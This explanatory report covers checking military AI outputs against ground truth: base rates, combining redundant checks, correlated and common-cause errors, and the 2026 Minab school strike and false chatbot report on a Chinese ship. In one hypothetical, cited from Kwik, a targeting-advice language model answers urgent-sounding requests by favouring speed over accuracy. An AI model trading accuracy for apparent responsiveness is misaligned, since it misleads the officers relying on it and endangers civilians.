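# Checking military AI outputs against ground truth with redundant and independent methods

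## What does it mean to check a military AI's output against ground truth?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite and drone imagery, propose targets and draft intelligence reports. Checking such an output against ground truth means comparing it with what was actually there or actually happened, or with the best available record of it. This is often harder in military work than in civilian life. An analyst who studies a building far behind a front line may never learn who was inside, whereas a bank usually learns within weeks whether a suspicious payment was fraud. Second sensors, second models, human reviewers and statistical audits are substitutes for direct inspection, and each can be wrong.

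Most of these programs are decision-support systems. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) uses the term for programs that help people decide about the use of force, for instance by identifying targets, sorting them or recommending courses of action. Autonomous weapons, in which AI is part of a physical weapon, are a separate class.

### What would make an output true

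The simplest output is a detection. The software draws a box on an image, labels it with a name such as "missile launcher" and usually adds a confidence score. The detection is true if an object of that kind was at that spot when the sensor recorded the image. It is false if the box contains only a shadow or a different kind of vehicle. It is also false if the box contains an inflatable decoy, even though the decoy looks like a launcher in the image.

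A site classification labels a place by its function, such as barracks, radar station or school. Whether the label is correct depends on how people use the buildings at a given date, and an overhead image shows use only indirectly, through vehicles, fences, antennas or a playground.

A ranked list of target nominations makes a legal claim as well as factual ones. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer on targeting in the 2026 Iran war, sets out the two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A nomination can therefore be false even when the detection is correct, as when the software finds a barracks that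 the army left years ago. The order of the list is harder to check because it depends on what the commander wants to achieve. An auditor can check the facts that went into the ranking, but the ranking itself is partly a judgement, which facts on the ground can't settle.

A generated intelligence report contains many claims, and each needs its own check. A reviewer has to check both that a sentence matches the source documents and that the source documents are right, because an accurate summary of a false report repeats its errors. Language models also introduce errors. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, trace these to training, in which a model learns what is statistically plausible and has no separate grasp of what is true. They describe a model that read a riddle explicitly stating that the surgeon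 was a boy's father, yet answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the web.

Longer outputs are more likely to contain an error. Stadelmann and colleagues apply a visual-inspection model that is right on 95% of image patches to items of 30 patches each. The chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. The same probability applies to an intelligence report of thirty statements, each 95% likely to be right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, fewer reports contain an error, but each flawed report contains several.

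### Kinds of ground truth, from strongest to weakest

Testers seldom have direct access to the truth, so they use a reference label, the recorded answer that stands in for ground truth in a test. These labels are made in very different ways, and one sensible way to rank them is by how much inference separates the recorded answer from what it describes.

1. Objects placed on a test range. The testers parked the launcher there themselves, so they know its type, its position and the hours it stood there. The weakness is relevance: a launcher on open desert may look little like one that a crew has hidden in an orchard.
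2. Inspection on site. Somebody walks up and looks. In war this usually requires control of the ground, and after a strike the inspector may find rubble.
3. Later confirmation from several sources, say a new image, an intercepted message and a witness. Its strength depends on whether the sources are really separate. Three reports that all copy a fourth amount to one.
4. An analyst's label on an image.
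5. An entry in a reference database.

The order is a rule of thumb. A careless inspection can be worse than a label on which five good analysts agree.

Analysts' labels and database entries need especially careful checking because people often treat these claims as the truth. In computer vision, human operators typically create the "ground-truth" data, for example by marking the boundaries of target objects, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper on testing such systems for the US Department of Defense. An analyst who labels an image often sees the same pixels as the detector, so a decoy that fools the analyst may fool the detector too, and the detector's error then counts as a success. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that a model also picks up any biased judgements in its training examples.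 If the team that labelled the training images also labels the test images, the model can score well by repeating the team's mistakes.

A database entry is weaker still, because it is usually someone's earlier conclusion without the evidence behind it. The user sees a coordinate, a category, and perhaps a date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) cites press accounts that US officers used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to set the coordinates for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

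An entry can also be correct when an analyst writes it and become false later, with no change to the file. Under the law of armed conflict, as the Just Security primer explains, a facility that armed forces once used reverts to civilian status when they no longer use it and nothing indicates that they will again. The legal definition of a military objective refers to "the circumstances ruling at the time". According to another Just Security article, this phrase requires a contemporaneous assessment of the object. As an invented example, suppose that all the entries for military sites in a database are correct at first, but 2% of the sites still in military use pass into civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, about 18% of those entries would be wrong (1 − 0.98^10).

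### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm occurs when the system reports something that is not there or misidentifies something that is. A miss occurs when it fails to report something that is there. The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the thing sought is present. Precision is the share of the system's positive reports that are correct. Engineers pair it with recall, the share of things actually present that the system finds.

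In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, so the base rate is 1%. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 90% of launchers and correctly clears 95% of other vehicles, but only 90 of its 585 reports are correct, a precision of about 15%. False alarms outnumber true reports because there are 99 times as many ordinary vehicles as launchers.

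Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of other vehicles that the detector wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely on a launcher as on any other vehicle (90% against 5%), so after a flag the odds are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. The flag is strong evidence, but launchers are so rare that most flagged vehicles are still something else. The same detector's precision would be about 95% in a convoy where half the vehicles are launchers, and below 2% where only one vehicle in a thousand is. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate, with recall unchanged, the engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 5% to about 0.1%.

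Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, hides the problem. This detector classifies 9,495 of 10,000 vehicles correctly, or about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

The detector produces no report for the ten launchers it missed, so reviewers won't find them even if they check all 585 reports carefully. To find them, reviewers have to sample the 9,415 vehicles that the detector passed over, of which about one in 940 is a launcher.

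### Testing a system and verifying one output

The 15% figure describes the detector's performance on one population of vehicles. An officer can use it as a starting estimate for any single report, but it doesn't help identify which 90 reports are correct. Testing a system and verifying a particular output are separate tasks, and doing one well does not accomplish the other.

A test runs the system over many cases with reference labels to calculate rates such as precision. Developers then apply those rates to new data on the assumption, as Stadelmann and colleagues put it, that the new data will resemble the old. A model good enough to find users probably works very well on average and for typical inputs, but any given result may still be wrong. It will produce an answer even for inputs far from its training examples. Stadelmann and colleagues list several techniques for estimating a model's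 uncertainty but judge that none removes the possibility of a confident error. Precision is especially likely to differ between the test and the field. If half the test set is launchers, the detector above has 95% precision on the test, but the same detector has only 15% in the field because launchers are much rarer there.

Some failures will escape any test. Kwik imagines an autonomous drone that passes extensive review, including checks on typical regional clothing, and then misidentifies civilians because of a local pattern that confuses it only from one angle. In another hypothetical case, officers under pressure type urgent-sounding requests to a language model that advises on targets, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, but they illustrate why no test programme can cover every possible situation in war. Kwik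 proposes continuing to assess systems after deployment and sharing what each failure reveals.

Verifying a single output requires fresh evidence about the specific vehicle or building, such as a newer image, data from a different sensor, or an account from someone who has been there. Confirming that one detected object is a launcher reveals almost nothing about the detector's error rate.

Getting fresh evidence means adding a further check, whose value depends on how it relates to the first. Redundancy means having more than one component or check able to do the same job, so that the system can survive one failure. Two analysts who both review every nomination provide redundancy, but if both look up the site in the same database, one stale entry can mislead them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Checks are independent if, among cases with the same true answer, their errors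 occur together no more often than chance predicts. The comparison is limited to such cases because two good checks will agree most of the time simply by both being right. For vehicles that are not launchers, the question is whether the second check tends to go wrong on the same ones as the first. Diversity is deliberate difference between checks in sensor, data, method or people, which designers introduce to make the errors less alike. Whether the resulting checks are independent has to be established by measuring their errors.

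### The legal duty to verify

The law partly determines how much of this checking an attacker must do. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The treaty had 175 states party in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. It does not bind the United States or Iran, which signed but never ratified it, or Israel, which did not sign. But its core targeting rules generally reflect customary international law, which binds all states, and the Just Security primer lists verification among the obligations that apply in the Iran war.

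The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. In July 2023 the Department of Defense added a section on this duty to its Law of War Manual, along with a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the department's General Counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and noted that the manual gives the department's views, not necessarily those of the whole government. Article 57 also contains a broader obligation to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that the United States accepts this obligation as customary law, but the Just Security primer reports that it does not. The primer is the safer guide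 because it cites the manual's paragraph on the point.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) traces the manual's wording to a statement the United Kingdom made when it ratified the protocol. Troops under fire can check less than planners who have a week, but the duty still applies from the first vetting of a proposed target to the moment of attack, and the same legal standards apply to a target that appears at short notice. Policy also partly determines the pace. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is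 always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. Decision-makers must believe in good faith, based on the available information, that the target is a military objective, and they may not attack on mere speculation. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue more generally against treating the required certainty as a set threshold, partly because targeting does not work that way in practice. So no level of precision makes a strike lawful by itself. But an officer who knew that eleven out of thirteen flags were false would find it hard to claim a good-faith belief from a flag alone, and would need to investigate further where feasible.

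Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers the software as well as the target. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders who rely on AI to process intelligence must also assess how reliable the system is. Kwik recommends repeated assessment as best practice but doesn't claim that the law already requires it. A similar dispute concerns the people who read the outputs. The manual lists measures such as training and red-teaming (having colleagues argue against the proposed conclusion) to counter the cognitive biases that lead to misidentification, but it treats them as precautions beyond what the law requires. The Lieber Institute commentary objects that once a military knows that these biases cause misidentification and knows how to reduce them, doing so is part of taking feasible precautions.

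## How did missing checks let errors through in 2026?

Two serious errors in US military intelligence became public in 2026. On 28 February, American missiles destroyed a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. US records still listed the site as a military facility. That spring, US troops prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

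AI software handled information in both cases. A chatbot introduced the error about the ship, but the Minab error came from a classification that people had entered years earlier and never corrected. A later check could catch either error only if it used something other than the old entry or the chatbot's answer. Most public information about both cases comes from anonymous officials, and some details conflict.

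### Minab: the old entry and the evidence against it

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* describes the Pentagon's internal investigation. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US records still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

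The main US target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of earlier Los Angeles Times reporting. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a spokesperson for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of the agency's analysts. A second lookup of Minab in the same database would have returned the same result.

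Satellite imagery could have contradicted the entry because it recorded the site itself. By 2017 builders had apparently finished walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch already existed, and its age would be only part of the explanation. Unless the image was too poor to show them, the people who prepared the target also failed to recognise the signs of a school.

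In 2019 at least one analyst correctly recorded changes at the site, but the digital tool they used had no link to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. The public accounts describe no other check that contradicted the database entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one. US personnel also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A rule that suspended a site's target status whenever an analyst recorded such a change would have forced someone to resolve the conflict.

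Public information offered another way to check the target. The school operated openly, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts now hope that software will compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. Such a comparison would be useful because public maps don't take their labels from a US military database. But the lack of a school or clinic on a map would prove little, since public maps may omit them.

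### Minab: the reviews before the strike

The target then went through what the military calls the "kill chain", the steps from identifying a target to attacking it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines more than 150 data inputs, now sits between the initial intelligence and the later review stages. Reviewers who relied on the file in Maven all started from the same classification, so their checks were less redundant than the number of reviewers suggested.

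Legal review checks the legal reasoning behind a strike but does little to check whether the description of the target is still true. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off it if anyone had identified the school. But lawyers apply the legal test to the facts they are given, so if the file describes a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, a careful lawyer will conclude that it is a military objective.

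Staff also had little time. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and working out how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, US Central Command (Centcom), which directed the strikes, used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. Staff who spend less time on a list have fewer chances to notice errors in it, although faster assembly doesn't itself make the entries less accurate.

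Target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, was one of the steps at which someone could have looked again. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

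Former military leaders described another step to Albergotti. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look over the targets, and if they notice an anomaly they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images in fine detail. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The order of the steps is a weakness because the software runs only after a person notices something odd, and a reviewer who has no older image to compare with the current one is unlikely to do so. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove that dependence, but it would also produce many alerts about harmless construction.

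The civilian harm mitigation teams might have offered a different view. The Biden administration built them up after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Review by these teams was not mandatory but had become routine. No member reviewed the Minab site, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was because of both the cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations.

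These specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess whether noncombatants are present, so they are more likely to find a school than someone rechecking the military file. But it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, and a team that took the building's function from the same database could have repeated the error. Staff numbers also limit how many targets a team can review. If each review took an hour (an invented figure), one person would need 25 forty-hour weeks to cover the first day's 1,000 targets, and ten people would need two and a half weeks. Even the full team would have had to start early or give priority to sites in towns.

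Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and officials could not explain why. Palantir says identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its responsibility. If both statements are right, the staff relied on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. This can be worse than knowing there is no check, because people who believe software checks for old data may look less carefully themselves.

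### The dispute over blame

Less than three weeks after the strike, the former officials and other people who spoke to Albergotti blamed humans. They said the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs failed to recognise changes at the site, and that analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information than the current human-led process.

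Officials directly involved in the Pentagon investigation told the Los Angeles Times that outdated intelligence was only one of several causes. They also cited the compressed schedule, the cuts in civilian protection staff and an overreliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

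The two accounts are mostly compatible. Both explain how the wrong entry came to exist, and one also explains why nobody caught it. Where they differ, the investigators' version deserves more weight on what the investigation found, because these officials took part in it. Albergotti's claim about AI is a prediction. Image-comparison software might well have flagged the new walls, but only if someone had run it on pictures from suitable dates. A language model given only the database entry would have had no evidence that the entry was wrong. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind targets, and one person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

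AI's role in choosing this target is less certain. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents, and writes that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on a list. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the Minab entry into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day. This supports the claim that planners relied on a platform containing AI, but it doesn't establish that an AI model picked the school.

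Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, warned Albergotti of "short-circuiting critical human review" by relying too much on machine outputs. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, he said, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the shortage of human checkers began long before the 2026 war.

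The full findings could settle some of these points, but the Pentagon had not published them by mid-October 2026. The investigation began in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the findings the same month, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Advisers to Hegseth have since told Pentagon staff that they intend to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was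 continuing. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had breached its duty to verify the target and that the lapse was worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report.

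### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the ship case, a check worked, though very late. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Many other outlets retold it, but their reports don't confirm it independently because they all depend on CNN's four sources.

Intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

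Most retellings of the CNN article indicate that the chatbot combined the sources, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst assembled them and fed them to the chatbot. The difference affects how easy the error was to catch. An analyst who chose the documents can reopen them and compare them with the answer, but if the chatbot did the searching, the analyst first has to find out what it used.

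The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, when reading the chatbot's answer. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the analyst did not detect the error, while TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* leaves open whether the analyst knew about it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, but the difference may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are mostly repackaged copies of commercial ones.

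The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This step couldn't catch the error because it started from the chatbot's conclusion. It also made the error harder for others to see. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian rendering of the CNN article, describes such a report as the kind of document that military officials trust. Software can now produce the format without an analyst studying the material. Before chatbots, an analyst usually had to spend time on the material to produce such a report, so a proper format was weak evidence that somebody had done the work.

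Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials reviewed the underlying intelligence. They found that a chatbot had produced the report's content and misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

The late review succeeded because the officials went back to the raw intelligence behind the finished report. A third or fourth reader of the report alone would probably have approved it too. But the review relied on the same raw intelligence as the chatbot. If the manifest had been forged, rereading it would not have revealed the error, and only an inspection or a separate source on the cargo could have done so. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the public knows that officials concluded the report was false but lacks the ground truth to confirm it.

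It is also unclear how much luck was involved in catching the error. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. A standing rule to check the sources before a boarding may have caught the error, though with little margin. But if it was caught only because one officer happened to have doubts, the next false report may get through.

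CNN's sources thought that more such reports were likely, and one said that chatbots had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence community. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports officials as saying that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A source familiar with current military policies said that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties. Some officials added that AI puts pressure on analysts to publish faster, and several sources thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. These are impressions rather than measurements, but even rare errors matter when the tools are used so widely. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's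 chatbot service, within five months, generating tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million put a false report into circulation, a rate invented here for illustration, there would be dozens of false reports.

### The request for inspector general reviews

After CNN's story, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and defence appropriations panels, wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. They asked for the agencies' internal watchdogs, the inspectors general, to have unrestricted access to examine both incidents, and for more of the findings to be made public. The letter relies on the same press reports available to everyone else, and Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish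 either failure.

The senators also wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", which no review process can guarantee. Their request for inspectors to look for other significant, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting is more practical. The public learned of Minab because so many children died and of the ship because people talked to reporters, so the two cases can't show how often such errors happen, but a search of internal records might.

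In the table, "database" marks checks that relied on the old classification of the Minab site, and "chatbot" marks checks that relied on the chatbot's answer about the cargo.

| Case | Check | Information it used | Could it have contradicted the error? | What happened | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Analyst's note of 2019 | Observed changes at the site | Yes | It contradicted the entry but never reached commanders | None |
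| Minab | Preparation of the target list in Maven | Database entry and other inputs | Staff expected so; Palantir says this was not its responsibility | The site emerged as a day-one target | Database |
| Minab | Legal review | Facts in the target file | Only if lawyers questioned those facts | Usual for listed targets; details for Minab unpublished | Database |
| Minab | Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Target file and imagery | Yes, if reviewers compared images from different dates | Usual practice; no reviewer stopped the strike | Database, in part |
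| Minab | Optional target vetting | Intelligence behind the target | Yes, with fresh evidence | Unclear whether it took place | Possibly database |
| Minab | Software comparison of images | Images from different dates | Yes | Unclear whether anyone requested it | None |
| Minab | Civilian harm review | Civilian surroundings of the target | Possibly | Did not take place | Possibly database |
| Ship | Analyst's reading of the answer | Chatbot's answer | Only by returning to the sources | The error passed into the report | Chatbot |
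| Ship | AI formatting of the report | Chatbot's answer | No | It made the error look like a normal report | Chatbot |
| Ship | Commanders' reading of the report | Formatted report | Not without the sources | They prepared to board | Chatbot |
| Ship | Officials' return to the underlying intelligence | Raw intelligence on the cargo | Yes | It stopped the boarding | Raw intelligence, but not the chatbot's answer |

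## When does a second check reduce error, and by how much?

A second check helps most when it is right about the cases the first check gets wrong. This is unlikely if both rely on the same database entry, as at Minab. How much a check helps depends on its error rates, the rule for combining its results with those of the other checks, and how often the checks are wrong on the same case.

### Rules for combining checks

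The invented detector from earlier finds 90 of the 100 missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles and wrongly flags 495 other vehicles. Suppose we add a second check with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the detector's.

One rule is to report a launcher only if both checks flag the vehicle. The second check confirms 90% of the 90 true reports and wrongly confirms 5% of the 495 false ones, which leaves 81 true reports and about 25 false ones. Precision rises from about 15% to about 77%, but the second check also rejects nine real launchers, so misses rise from 10 to 19.

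If a flag from either check is enough to report a launcher, the pair misses a launcher only when both checks miss it. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the pair misses about one of the hundred launchers. False reports nearly double, to about 965, because each check adds its own.

A third check makes a majority vote possible. If each check errs independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. That comes to 2.8% for launchers and 0.7% for other vehicles.

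| Rule | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Both must agree | 81 | 19 | 25 | 77% |
| Either suffices | 99 | 1 | 965 | 9% |
| Two of three | 97 | 3 | 72 | 58% |

The two-of-three majority vote beats a single detector on both kinds of error, but whether it is the best choice depends on how bad each error is. Suppose missing a launcher does as much harm as *M* false reports. Of the four rules in the table, the majority vote then does the least total harm when *M* is between about 3 and 500. Above that range it is better to accept a flag from either check, and below it, it is better to require both checks to agree. A false report that leads straight to a strike can kill people, so *M* may well be below 3 for a planner choosing what to bomb. It may be far higher for a crew who only have to take cover.

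The rules also differ in the work they require. When both checks must agree, the second needs to examine only the 585 flagged vehicles, which adds little work but leaves the detector's ten misses uncorrected. Accepting a flag from either check requires running both checks on all 10,000 vehicles. A majority vote requires the same two full passes, plus a third check of the roughly 960 vehicles on which the first two disagree.

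### Checks that repeat each other's errors

The figure of 25 false reports depends on the second check's errors being independent of the detector's. The second check might instead repeat half of the detector's false alarms, perhaps because both misclassify one kind of fuel truck as a launcher. About 248 false reports would then remain, and precision would be only about 25%.

If the second check were independent, its flag, like the detector's, would be 18 times as likely on a launcher as on another vehicle. But among vehicles that the detector has already flagged, this second check flags 90% of the launchers and 50% of the rest, so its flag is only 1.8 times as likely on a launcher. Over all vehicles, it still misses 10% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so testing each check separately would not reveal the problem.

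A correlation coefficient, ρ, measures this overlap. First fix the true answer, for instance by considering only vehicles that are not launchers. Let *X*₁ equal 1 if the first check errs and 0 if it doesn't, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second check. The averages of these variables are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *X*₁*X*₂ equals 1 only when both checks err, so its average is the probability of a joint error. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

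Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = P(both err) − *p*₁*p*₂.

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so

P(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If both error rates are 5%, the joint rate is 0.25% when ρ is 0 and 5% when ρ is 1, because the second check then errs whenever the first does. The check that repeats half the false alarms has a ρ of about 0.47. Even a ρ of 0.1 nearly triples the joint rate, from 0.25% to about 0.73%.

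The more accurate the individual checks are, the larger the factor by which a given positive correlation between their errors raises the joint error rate above what independence predicts. If each check errs once in a thousand cases, multiplying the two rates predicts a joint error once in a million cases, but a ρ of 0.1 makes it about a hundred times as likely.

Correlated misses are better when both checks must agree, because the pair loses any launcher that either check misses. If the second check misses five of the ten launchers that the detector missed, the pair loses 15 launchers instead of 19. If a flag from either check is enough, the pair loses only the launchers that both miss, so the same overlap means five lost launchers instead of one. Designers should therefore worry most about overlap in the kind of error that their rule is supposed to remove.

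### Common causes and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers led the work on common-cause failures. In their course slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

The simplest of the methods is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failure probability *p* into two parts. The part β*p* comes from causes that disable all the components at once. The rest, (1 − β)*p*, comes from causes that strike each component separately. Two components fail together if the shared cause occurs or if both happen to fail on their own, so

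P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.005 and coincidence about 0.002. The total is about 0.007, compared with 0.0025 if the errors were independent.

In this model, adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping much. Requiring three such checks to agree lowers the joint false-alarm rate only from 0.0070 to 0.0051. Further checks cannot bring it below 0.005, or about 50 false reports among the 9,900 ordinary vehicles. If misses are independent, each added check also rejects a tenth of the remaining launchers. Looking for the shared cause of the false alarms then makes more sense than adding another check.

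The model's weakness is that someone has to supply β, which varies with the type of error. For reviewers at Minab who took the site's classification from the same file, β was close to 1 for an outdated classification. It may have been much lower for a mistyped coordinate, which a reviewer could notice on a map.

### Separately written programs

One way to avoid shared causes of error is to have people work separately. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams write their own version of a program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. Some advocates also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many cases and counting an output as correct whenever both versions produced it. This substitutes agreement for ground truth, and it works only if the versions rarely make the same mistake.

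*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student because a common set might have filtered out common faults. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted "gold" program, the reference.

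Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would lead us to expect about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Training at the same university doesn't explain the overlap, because the common faults involved programs from both universities.

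About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had independently made the same mistake in the same difficult part of the problem.

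In a later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the same researchers gave the average failure rate as 0.07% for a single program and 0.004% for a group of three that decided by majority. Voting therefore still cut failures by a factor of somewhat under 20. The published rates imply that the factor would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

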